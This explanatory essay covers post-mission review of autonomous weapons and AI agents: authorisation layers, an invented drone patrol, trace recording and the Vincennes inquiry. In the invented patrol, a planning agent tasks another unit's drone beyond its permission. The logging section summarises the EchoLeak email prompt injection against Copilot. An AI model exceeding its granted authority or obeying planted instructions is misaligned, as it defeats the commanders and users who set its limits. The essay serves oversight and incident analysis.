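# Post-mission review of autonomous weapons and AI agents

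## What a post-mission review is and why testing beforehand is not enough

A post-mission review is a structured comparison of what an autonomous weapon or AI agent did on a mission with what the people responsible for it had authorised. Commanders, legal advisers and engineers carry out the review together and then decide how the system may be used in future. They may leave it as it is, reduce the area or hours in which it may act, remove one of its tools, require a person's approval for a step it used to take alone, or withdraw it from service. The commander knows what the mission was for and the legal adviser knows what the rules of engagement permitted, but an engineer is usually needed to read the logs and work out what the system was responding to.

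### The basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition, which has changed little since 2012. When it reissued its directive on these weapons in 2023, it dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text still defines an operator as a person. States have not agreed on an international definition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) also uses a similar definition and explains that such a weapon applies force when its sensors match something around it to a stored target profile, so the people who configure and launch it will not necessarily know the exact target, place or time of the attack. A commander may find out what the weapon hit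 only by checking afterwards.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or courses of action, and a person decides. Reviewers must therefore examine both the proposal and what the person did with it. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as databases or other software without approval of each step. Some systems fit both categories. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example.

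The authorised envelope is the set of conditions within which a system may act: the place and time, the permitted targets, the actions and tools it may use, and the human approvals it needs. A constraint is one limit within that envelope. For example, a ban on firing north of a certain river is a constraint, whether it is imposed by a written order, the navigation software or a switch that cuts power to the weapon. A deviation is behaviour outside the envelope, whether or not it causes harm. A drone that leaves its permitted area has deviated even if it returns without firing. If a drone stays within every limit but its blast kills a passer-by, it has not deviated, and the reviewers have to ask whether somebody set the limits badly.

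### Four practices it draws on

The army after-action review is a discussion among the people who took part about how their unit can do better. In the version the U.S. Army (2013) teaches, the facilitator begins with what was supposed to happen, using the commander's intent and the operations order, and then establishes what did happen. NWCG (2023), the body that coordinates US wildfire agencies, circulates the Army's rule of thumb, which is to spend a quarter of the time on the plan and the facts, a quarter on the causes, and half on what to do next time. Soldiers can remember what they learned, but a machine will go on as before until somebody changes its software, settings or orders.

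In the assessment phase of the targeting cycle, after a strike, staff estimate the damage, judge whether the munition worked and recommend whether to attack again. They want to know whether the strike had the intended effect, not whether the system kept to its authorisation, and a weapon can destroy the right building after breaking its limits on the way. Outsiders cannot check how current US doctrine handles this for AI. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine that April without releasing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

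An accident or legal inquiry usually starts from harm or a suspected violation, and investigators try to establish what caused it or who is responsible. Boulanin and colleagues argue that using an autonomous weapon is lawful only if someone can trace its operation and effects back to particular people, because otherwise nobody can establish responsibility for a violation. A post-mission review needs the same tracing, but it can start even when nothing went wrong on the mission.

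Software companies hold post-incident reviews after an outage or a security breach. Engineers reconstruct the timeline from logs, look for the conditions that allowed the failure, and assign each repair to someone. Many firms keep blame out of the meeting so that people will talk. Participants look for changes to the system that would prevent a recurrence, and they seldom discuss whether the system had lawful authority to act.

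### What testing leaves over

The US Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to have shown appropriate performance "under realistic conditions". But its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims only to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The 2012 directive's list of causes of failure, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, includes coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which testers cannot stage beforehand. The 2023 directive contains a similar list.

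Testing beforehand is not enough, partly because there are too many possible inputs to try. Testers have always sorted inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and tried a few from each. Richard and colleagues show how this can fail, using a hypothetical agent that proposes moving units. One proposal shifts a maintenance unit between support areas. Another reassigns the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester may put them in one class and sample only the harmless one. An agent also chooses which sources to query, so some of its inputs do not exist until it is running, and a retrieved document may contain text that the model treats as an instruction.

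Testing can also miss rare faults, even in simple systems. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 encounters, a test campaign of 1,000 independent encounters has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.905). In a fleet that then has 20,000 encounters in service, the fault has about an 86 per cent chance of occurring at least once.

Real faults may be concentrated in particular conditions. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) imagines drones that mistake civilians for targets when they view a regional clothing pattern from one angle. Testers had included typical local dress but not that angle, and several platoons in the region have similar incidents within a month. In his other hypothetical, officers under pressure type urgent-sounding prompts to a targeting adviser built on a language model, and the model starts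 to favour speed over accuracy. Kwik concedes that simulating stress might have exposed this, but testers who know they are in a simulation may write differently from officers who are not in one. He proposes assessing systems repeatedly as they are used, because some failures can be discovered only through use.

A third problem affects only systems that keep a memory. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group and hands it from one watch to the next. The agent passes on its own earlier inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which. After some weeks, its behavior is shaped by accumulated inferences that were not there during testing. Ordinary configuration control doesn't call for a retest, because the software version has not changed. Freezing the memory would keep the agent as it was tested, but would also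 remove the ability the navy wanted it for.

### Fielding as a continuing decision

That study, published in August 2026 by a group in Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, is the broadest treatment of the problem for agents in command and control, the work of directing forces. The group screened 26 documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, extracted 240 distinct testing and evaluation practices, and worked out what each assumes about the system being tested. Drawing on this analysis and interviews with a dozen experts, the group identified eight assumptions and judged that agentic systems weaken all of them.

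| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that a sample can represent | It constructs new actions while running |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs beforehand | It chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms stay fixed | Their number can grow after deployment |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so variation builds up |
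| Stability | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour with no declared change |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another text generated on the spot |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Opacity, adaptation and delegation reduce both |

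The arithmetic above holds only if trials are independent, which the fourth row calls into question. On composability, the study cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that this was an adversarial pairing of models, and no military system was involved.

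They argue that confidence in a fielded system requires a claim about how it will behave, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. With AI agents, a military can still make the claim and run the tests, but the argument connecting them is weaker. A programme can therefore complete every required test and still have little basis for predicting how the agent will behave in the field. A military might still be able to show that an agent is fit for one narrowly defined role, that a separate mechanism checks its most consequential actions before they take effect, and that its behaviour varies from run to run only within a known range. But even these narrower claims depend on methods that are still immature.

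Some of the missing evidence can come only from using the system, through monitoring and staged fielding. The paper concludes that the determination to field a system becomes "a continuing act". Somebody has to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and there must be set conditions under which the evidence is no longer valid. Missions then provide part of the evidence for keeping the system in use, and somebody has to examine them. The paper leaves open how large a change in behaviour should trigger fresh testing or withdrawal.

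The study inferred the strain on testing mainly from descriptions of agents and test methods, and ran no trials. It used only public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps, and it recruited interviewees through personal contacts. It also excluded narrow rule-based systems and classical machine learning. Several rows of the table therefore do not apply to a munition with a fixed image classifier and no memory, though it can still encounter a clothing pattern that nobody tested. The case for review after use is strongest where an agent keeps memory or gains new tools, because its design then makes the fielded system differ from the tested one.

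Few published accounts describe a complete military review of an autonomous system, so much of the procedure has to come from doctrine, scholars' proposals and related inquiries. These include inquiries by AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026.

The work starts before the mission, when the commander and staff write down the envelope precisely enough for somebody to check behaviour against it later. During the mission they keep records from which others can reconstruct events. Afterwards they choose which missions deserve a full review and bring together the commanders, lawyers and engineers, who decide whether the system deviated and look for the cause. Meanwhile, somebody with the authority decides whether the system may stay in use and under what restrictions. Engineers and commanders then turn the findings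 into a changed constraint, in an order, software or hardware, and test it before the system relies on it. The revised envelope becomes the authorisation for the next mission.

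## Writing down what the system is authorised to do

Reviewers can recognise a deviation only by comparing what a system did with a written statement of what people had allowed it to do. If a commander defines a drone's patrol area by its four corners, anyone with the flight log can check whether it went too far, which would be impossible if she had only told it to patrol "near the ridge". The statement must also be written before launch and kept where nobody can change it unnoticed, because people who know how a mission ended can easily believe they had meant something they never wrote down.

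The limits on a system are seldom all in one document. In Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume, the Dutch marine and legal scholar Mark Roorda separates the legal requirements on a weapon's use from the operational ones (the commander's intent, direct orders, tactical directives, rules of engagement and special instructions). The system's settings add further limits, which the lawyers may never see.

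### The layers of authorisation

States arrange these matters differently, but six layers usually bear on a mission.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who may change it | In a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | States, through treaties, custom and legislation | States | Prevails over every other layer |
| Conditions from the legal review | The state's weapons reviewers | The reviewers, through a re-review | Commanders may not relax them |
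| Rules of engagement | Government and senior headquarters | Whoever issued them, or a superior; lower commanders may tighten them | Prevail over the mission order |
| Mission order | The commander, with staff and a legal adviser | That commander or a superior | Prevails over wider machine settings |
| Engineered operating limits | Manufacturer and programme engineers; operators load the values for each mission | Engineers, or operators within a preset range | Determine what the system can do, but give no authority |
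| Software permissions | System administrators and integrators | Administrators, sometimes within minutes | Also give access without authority |

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, to refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and to take feasible precautions. It can also require people to call off an attack that every other layer permits, if they learn that the target is civilian.

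Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". If it would be unlawful only in some, the reviewers can attach conditions, such as approving a munition for open desert but forbidding it in towns. Those conditions apply to the version they examined. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that an update or retraining after the review may leave a state using a system nobody reviewed. They propose registering the state of the model together with the review, so that a later check can detect any change.

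Commanders receive their rules of engagement from higher command and must ask it for wider ones. In a coalition, each state answers for its own forces and may add restrictions, known as national caveats. Richard and colleagues imagine a national system joining a shared coalition network, bringing its own rules of engagement and chain of approval. As soon as it joins, the certified inventory of connected systems is out of date, and so is the boundary that showed what each nation answered for, though technicians may treat the change as connecting one more system.

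*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarises Australia's system of control, in which the rules of engagement and targeting permissions come in the last of five stages. By then the government has set the legal and policy foundations, testers and lawyers have examined the weapon, and ministers have given strategic guidance and approved the deployment. After force has been used, evaluators may review any of the stages, so officials must keep an auditable trail of decisions throughout. Australian defence policy also requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI, and staff must document every delegation of that officer's authority. A reviewer can then find out who gave a permission and whether that person was entitled to give it.

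These upper layers change too, so reviewers need the text that was in force on the day of the mission. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. By November, Blycha and colleagues had found no public evidence of an update.

Engineers have long built limits into the weapons themselves. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the US military restricted its autonomous weapons to a library of approved targets, a fixed search area and a fixed search time. One of them, LOCAAS, could fly out about 70 miles, search a "kill box" of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended attacks, especially over larger areas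 or longer searches. Limits on search area and time therefore serve safety as well as planning.

Software permissions are the easiest layer to overlook. As Richard and colleagues put it, an agent exercises whatever authority its tools enable, whether or not a commander authorised it. An administrator who gives a planning agent a login to the sensor-tasking system may be letting it task every unit's sensors.

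An action needs permission at every layer, and this rule settles most conflicts between layers. The authorised envelope therefore includes only what all the layers permit. If the rules of engagement permit attacks until noon, the order permits them until 10:00 and the software allows them until midnight, the authority to attack ends at 10:00. The drone can still fire at 11:00, but it would be acting without authority. If the software instead locks the weapon at 09:00, the commander loses an hour in which she was entitled to attack, but the drone has not exceeded its authority.

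This rule fails when two limits require conflicting actions. An order might require a drone to stay inside a set area, but also to fly straight home if its link fails, on a route that crosses the area's boundary. Neither limit is narrower than the other, and the drone cannot obey both. Somebody has to write down before launch which limit prevails, because nobody can reach the drone once its link has failed.

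### An invented patrol

The following mission is invented, and it supplies the worked examples from here on. A commander sends an armed drone to look for enemy radars. Its classifier, the software that labels objects in the sensor image, gives each label a score between 0 and 1. At headquarters a planning agent decides where to point sensors. The order sets these limits:

- The drone may fly only in a box of 4 km by 3 km, from 06:00 to 07:30.
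- It may engage only mobile radars, and only when the classifier score is at least 0.90 and an operator has confirmed the target.
- After 20 seconds without a link it must begin its return within 5 seconds, that is, no later than 25 seconds after losing the link.
- The planning agent may task only its own unit's sensors.

The drone flies itself, but an operator confirms each target. For the attack, it is therefore a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon system as defined earlier.

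Even limits as plain as these need precise definitions. Whether the drone is "inside the box" could be judged by its own position estimate or by a ground radar track. The time since losing the link could be measured from the last message received or from when the drone detects the loss. The return could be counted as starting when the software commands it or when the drone turns. When a limit is measured in seconds or metres, the choice of definition can determine whether the system kept to it.

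### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, takes her model from medicine. Patients sign advance care directives to record which treatments they would refuse once they can no longer decide for themselves. She proposes an advance control directive for periods when an autonomous system will be out of contact, or acting too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down fast scenarios and speed up slow ones, so that people could think each decision through at a human pace. Devitt suggests nine contents:

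1. a general description of the system, including its range, sensors and vulnerabilities
2. the operational context, such as terrain, weather and team requirements
3. the types of mission authorised, and their parameters
4. the governing frameworks, including legal obligations
5. the commander's goals, risk preferences, values and direction
6. who is responsible for which functions, separating those the manufacturer designed from those the commander authorised
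7. safety procedures
8. arrangements for damaged or lost platforms
9. the records to be kept for after-action review

For the invented patrol, the third item would list the box, the hours and the permitted target. Reviewers would use the sixth to decide whether to ask the manufacturer or the commander about the return timer, and the ninth would ensure they had a log to consult. The commander's values are harder to use because nobody can tell from a flight log whether a drone respected them, but they may help reviewers judge whether the numerical limits were well chosen.

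A patient's directive loses force if doctors misled the patient about the treatment. Devitt argues that, similarly, a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not really authorised what follows. It would therefore make sense to file the briefing with the directive, so that reviewers can see, for example, if engineers knew that the classifier performed badly in low sun and never told the commander.

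She acknowledges extensive evidence that advance directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every way it might develop. She answers that machines can be limited, and that an autonomous system will not be able to change its mind or depart from the authorised actions.

But a machine whose goals never change will still follow its plan in a situation the plan didn't cover, and commanders will find it as hard to foresee every situation as patients and doctors do. Systems also depart from their authorised actions, through faults or because an agent finds an unexpected route to its goal. Devitt's directive is a good checklist for a baseline, but it leaves the specific prohibitions and operating limits to each state, so staff still have to write them.

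### Operational design domains

Developers of self-driving cars declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive, such as road types, speeds and weather. They also state what the car must be able to do in those conditions, and testers draw scenarios from the domain. Richard and colleagues consider using the same method for command and control. Testers who cannot list everything an agent might do could at least report how much of the declared domain they covered.

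The method would add visibility limits, which the order for the invented patrol lacks. If fog came down at 06:40, the drone could be inside its box and within its hours but well outside the conditions its classifier was built for. With a declared domain, reviewers would know to check the weather.

Contested terrain is much harder to describe in advance than a road network. James Anderson and John Matsumura, writing in Williams and Scharre's volume, point out that civilian users can choose surroundings to suit the machine. A farmer can build electronic kill switches into the field where an autonomous harvester works, and a cleaning firm can run its machines at night behind locked doors. Armed forces have to "go where the fight is", among smoke and debris, and they may fail in their mission if they slow down for safety. An enemy who discovers that a classifier fails in smoke will also make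 smoke, so the system is most likely to meet the conditions that are most likely to defeat it.

Leaving the domain is also harder to handle. A car that runs into a snowstorm can often pull over, but a drone above enemy positions may have nowhere safe to stop, so the order has to specify what the drone should do instead. A design domain covers only where a machine should work properly, and the people who write it do not decide what the machine may attack. The domain therefore belongs with the engineered limits, and the upper layers still have to come from another source.

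### A machine-readable mission plan

Blycha and colleagues want software to apply the order directly. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a planner drafts the mission plan in the usual operation-order format and pairs paragraphs with fixed rules. Each rule has a condition, an act it permits or forbids, and any required notice. When an officer approves the plan, the system signs it cryptographically and records the officer as the person who set its scope.

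A runtime check then compares each proposed action with the rules and returns one of four verdicts. It can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a central system when the rule depends on information the device does not hold. The fictional example is a search and rescue drone in the mountains, where the link is expected to drop. Four rules run on a chip inside the drone and two run on the central system. While the drone is out of contact, it cannot receive a recall, but the chip still blocks manoeuvres outside its rules, and the drone's authority lapses at limits the planner set beforehand. When the link returns, the drone sends back its record of verdicts and the central system applies the other two rules.

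Most of the invented patrol would translate easily, because the box, the hours and the return deadline are already numbers, and the operator's confirmation becomes an escalation. The architecture limits the planning agent with a "permission ceiling", which prevents anyone from delegating more authority than they hold and which no later delegation can raise. If the commander's credential covers only her unit's sensors, the agent cannot receive a valid credential for a neighbouring unit's sensors. But if an administrator made her credential too broad, the ceiling will be too high.

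The instruction to engage only mobile radars does not translate in the same way. The software can test whether a vehicle is labelled "radar" with a score of at least 0.90, but a vehicle can pass that test without being a radar. The paragraph and its paired rule would then conflict, so the officer who approves the plan needs to have settled which one counts as the authorisation. Richard and colleagues make a related point: a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than a provable property, so they would reserve formal checking for the limits of the envelope.

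Blycha and colleagues accept much of this. They leave distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and they do not treat their architecture as a substitute for an Article 36 review. They describe its protections as design claims that still need a formal specification and a threat model. Simulations comparing it with existing controls were still running when they wrote, and they left its application to lethal autonomous weapons for another paper. The architecture is useful for drafting an order, but there is no published evidence yet that it reduces harm.

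### Why "military objective" is not a sensor threshold

Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A sensor can measure an object's shape, heat and emissions, but not how the enemy intends to use it or what advantage destroying it would offer at that moment. Two identical radars may have different legal status because one directs missiles and the other guides airliners.

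The confidence score is also weaker evidence than it looks. In Devitt's example, a ground vehicle's classifier reports 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. That figure describes how well the image fits the model, so the object might be a set of cardboard wheels put there to fool the classifier. In fog, the model might label every vehicle a truck.

How often a high score is right also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.90 or more to 95 per cent of radars and 1 per cent of lorries. In an area with 2 radars and 200 lorries, it would on average flag 1.9 radars and 2 lorries as radars, so slightly more than half of the flagged objects would be lorries. With the same software and threshold in an area with 2 radars and 10 lorries, it would on average flag 1.9 radars and 0.1 lorries, so about 95 per cent of the flagged objects would be radars.

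A crude criterion can therefore be adequate where the surroundings make mistakes unlikely. CNAS describes CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. It did not respond to surface ships and released a torpedo only when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

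Roorda argues that no rule of humanitarian law requires the weapon itself to distinguish targets or weigh civilian harm. People have to decide in which circumstances a system with its particular abilities may operate. A commander who sets a threshold of 0.90 for one box for 90 minutes is judging that anything scoring that high in the box during that time will be a lawful target once the operator has confirmed it. She should record both the threshold and her grounds for that judgement, such as a report that civilian traffic has left the road, so that reviewers can check whether those grounds still held when the weapon was used.

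### What happened on the invented patrol

The records of the invented patrol contain four events for the reviewers to judge:

- **(a)** The drone was outside the box for 18 seconds, by up to 140 m.
- **(b)** It began its return 29 seconds after losing the link.
- **(c)** It struck a civilian lorry that the classifier had scored 0.93 as a radar and the operator had confirmed.
- **(d)** The planning agent tasked a neighbouring unit's drone and obtained useful images.

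## Recording the mission and reconstructing what happened

Reviewers can judge the four events on the invented patrol only if someone arranged before launch to keep the right data. The drone's position log is enough to show that it spent 18 seconds outside the box. To find out why the classifier scored a civilian lorry 0.93 as a radar, engineers also need the image it processed, the software version it was running and a copy of what was on the operator's screen.

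### What to record

A trace is the time-ordered record of a system's inputs, outputs, actions and tool calls. The last four rows of this table apply only to agents built on language models.

| What to record | What reviewers can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs and sensor settings | What was in view, and whether glare, smoke or jamming had degraded it |
| Model outputs and scores | How the software labelled each object, and how close the other labels came |
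| Software and model version | Whether testers and lawyers had examined the version that flew |
| Constraints in force, with every change | Which limits applied at each moment |
| Commands and their source | Whether a person, the autopilot or an agent started an action |
| Link status | Whether anybody could have stepped in |
| The operator's display and inputs | What the operator could see when confirming, and for how long |
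| Prompts and instructions | What people asked the agent to do |
| Memory, at the start and after each change | Which earlier inferences the agent was working from |
| Tool calls and responses | What the agent did, with whose login, and what came back |
| Messages between agents | Whether an error or instruction came from another agent |

Developers can easily log what the model produced and forget to log what the operator saw. The classifier may have scored an object 0.93 for "radar" and 0.91 for "lorry", while the screen showed only a red box marked "radar". Reviewers who had the scores but no record of the screen would think the operator had ignored a warning.

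The trace should also include objects that the classifier rejected. If it contains only the lorry that scored 0.93, nobody can tell whether that score was unusual or whether a dozen other lorries scored 0.88 the same morning.

### Black boxes for robots and agents

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed giving robots an equivalent of the aircraft flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that records all relevant data, including the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, the component that checks proposed actions against ethical rules. According to that paper, an investigator could then discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a governor made of written rules, because its recorded states show which rule applied. But a neural network's internal states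 are a huge set of numbers, and even a complete copy would not explain why the network classified a lorry as a radar. The paper leaves open which data to record, how often, and over what period.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes recording sensor data (including sampled and compressed camera images), the commands sent to the motors, the actual positions of the joints, and the high-level decisions of the robot's software. With both the command and the joint position, an investigator can distinguish a bad decision from a good one that a jammed motor failed to carry out. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for such a recorder, intended for near misses as well as accidents. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) adds that the recorder should have its own power supply and copy the robot's data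 traffic without interfering with it.

In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with a volunteer wearing an exoskeleton to try out an investigation. Other volunteers interviewed the victim and witnesses and considered their testimony alongside the black box data. This was civilian work, and none of these recorders had to withstand jamming or a missile strike.

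In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose similar records for software agents. They want developers to keep every input and output of both the model and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles the agent's prompts and runs its tools. In one of their examples, a programming agent fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages. A reviewer with only the model's log might think the agent was careless, but the scaffolding's log would show that some of the messages never reached it.

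Developers would also keep the exact version and settings of the system and a log of changes, so that investigators could check whether a recent update had introduced the fault. For each tool, they would record what the agent tried to do with it, what it returned, its state before and after, and how the agent got access. On the invented patrol, the access record would show whose login the planning agent used to task the neighbouring unit's drone.

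Because prompts and tool responses can contain private information, Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers should keep and hand over on request. They illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public notices described the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's outputs to find out. The example does not test how well the framework works on a complete set of logs.

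### Keeping the record usable

In event (b) on the invented patrol, the drone missed its deadline by four seconds, and the clocks on two machines can easily disagree by more than that. Suppose the ground station had recorded the loss of the link at 06:52:10, the drone had recorded the start of its return at 06:52:39, and the drone's clock was 5 seconds fast. The real interval would be 24 seconds, and the drone would have met its deadline. On the invented patrol the drone timed both events on its own clock, so a constant clock error would not change the 29-second interval. Satellite navigation signals normally keep machines on the same time, but an enemy who jams the link may jam those signals too, and the drone's clock then begins to drift.

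Reviewers also need to know if somebody has edited the log. Engineers can store a cryptographic hash of the previous entry with each new one. A hash is a short code computed from the entry's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. To hide a change to one entry, a person would have to recompute every later hash. Somebody who controls the recorder could do this, so the system should regularly send its latest hash to someone outside the unit, such as the legal adviser. Hashes cannot reveal data that was already false when recorded, such as the position log of a drone whose navigation an enemy had deceived.

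Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second takes up about 187 megabytes a second, or roughly 1 terabyte for a 90-minute patrol. Compressed to 4 megabits a second, the same patrol takes up 2.7 gigabytes. But compression discards detail, and the classifier may score the compressed picture of the lorry differently. One compromise is to compress everything and also keep ten seconds of original frames around each possible target, which adds about 1.9 gigabytes per target.

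Someone must also decide when to delete the data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a default period that developers can extend for an investigation, and longer storage for agents whose tools or tasks make serious incidents more likely.

A thirty-day retention period may be too short for a military. After a US strike in Syria on 3 May 2023, reports of a civilian death surfaced quickly. The head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs US forces in the Middle East, ordered a joint investigation on 6 June, 34 days after the strike, according to CENTCOM's *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024). Subordinate staff had carried out initial reviews by then and could have stopped any deletion. But lawmakers accused CENTCOM of waiting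 at least two weeks to open even a preliminary inquiry, 3 News Now reported in *US mistakenly killed civilian in airstrike targeting al Qaeda leader in Syria*. It is safer to suspend deletion automatically as soon as anyone reports harm.

If a drone crashes, its recorder may be lost with it. While it has a link, the drone should send the ground a summary of its position, the limits in force and the scores it assigns to possible targets. At 200 bytes a second, the summary takes about 1 megabyte for the whole patrol. It stops when the link fails, which is also when nobody can supervise the drone. Reviewers then depend on radar tracks, other aircraft and whatever they can recover from the wreck. The enemy may reach the wreck first, so engineers should encrypt the recorder's data.

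### Building the timeline

The first step is to secure the record. Before anyone restarts the drone or updates its software, a technician copies its memory, computes a hash of the copy and locks the original away. Everyone who handles the original or the copy signs for it. An AI agent may have to stop work while this happens, because otherwise it will keep changing its own memory and the state of its tools.

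Engineers then align the clocks using messages two machines exchanged. Suppose the ground station sends a message when its own clock reads 100.0 seconds. The drone answers at once, when its clock reads 102.3, and the answer reaches the ground station at 100.6. The round trip took 0.6 seconds. If both legs took equally long, the drone answered at 100.3 by the ground station's clock, so the drone's clock was 2.0 seconds ahead. If another exchange 80 minutes later shows it 3.6 seconds ahead, and the clock drifted steadily, engineers can subtract 2.8 seconds from an entry in the drone's log made halfway between the two exchanges.

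Reviewers can put all the records on one timeline, marking where each entry came from. An operator's recollection that he confirmed the target "about ten seconds" after the alert should not look the same as a logged keystroke.

A reconstruction should show where the log has gaps. If the drone's log is blank for 12 seconds, an analyst who draws a smooth line between the positions on either side has made up that part of the flight. Reviewers can still work out how far the drone could have flown. At a top speed of 40 metres a second, it cannot have covered more than 480 metres in that time, which may be enough to rule out a visit to a village 2 km away.

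### The Vincennes recordings

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded radar data and much of what the crew did at their consoles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how a courier took the tapes under chain of custody to a naval laboratory in Virginia, where analysts copied all but a fraction of one tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team then combined the data with testimony and written logs from three American ships. In their chronology, they underlined the entries that came from the tapes and warned that some of the other times were estimates.

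The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Altitude readings from its transponder also rose throughout. But shortly before the captain fired, a crew member repeatedly reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, and several others remembered its altitude as around 7,800 feet. The ship's own report later that day also put the aircraft at that altitude and descending.

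One supervisor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet. The inquiry found that it had been at that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. The inquiry could not fully explain the reports of a descent before the launch. The crew member might have misread his display, or he might have read out the range, which others mistook for the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously made the data fit the attack he expected.

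The tapes also helped explain why the crew had identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. An operator had received a military transponder code and linked it to the approaching aircraft. Analysts found that he had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while his equipment kept reading signals from around the airport, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

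Technicians could not extract data from the display system, so nobody could determine what the captain and two senior officers had done at their consoles. No other ship had tapes, though witnesses on the USS Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing. The recorded altitude was correct, but it did not appear on the large screens used by the captain, who had to decide whether to fire. He relied on his officers to read it from smaller displays.

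The Los Angeles Times, in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, compared Fogarty's findings with the first public account by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found it was climbing and inside the corridor. The US military was investigating itself, and officials removed many passages from the report before publishing it. However, the altitude finding contradicted the ship's own account, so investigators are unlikely to have shaped it to protect the crew.

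### Replaying the inputs

Once the timeline is ready, engineers can run the recorded inputs through the same software version. For a classifier, this first tests whether the record is correct and complete. If the image of the lorry scores 0.93 again, they probably have the right image and the right version. If it scores 0.71, something is missing, perhaps a camera setting or the uncompressed frame. They need to resolve the discrepancy before using the replay to look for causes.

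An agent built on a language model may act differently each time it runs, even with identical inputs. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually chooses among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to record the temperature and the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Even with the same seed, a server that groups its calculations differently can introduce small rounding differences. These can change a word, and one changed word near the start may lead the agent to a different plan. Reviewers may also be unable to rerun the exact model if its provider has withdrawn it.

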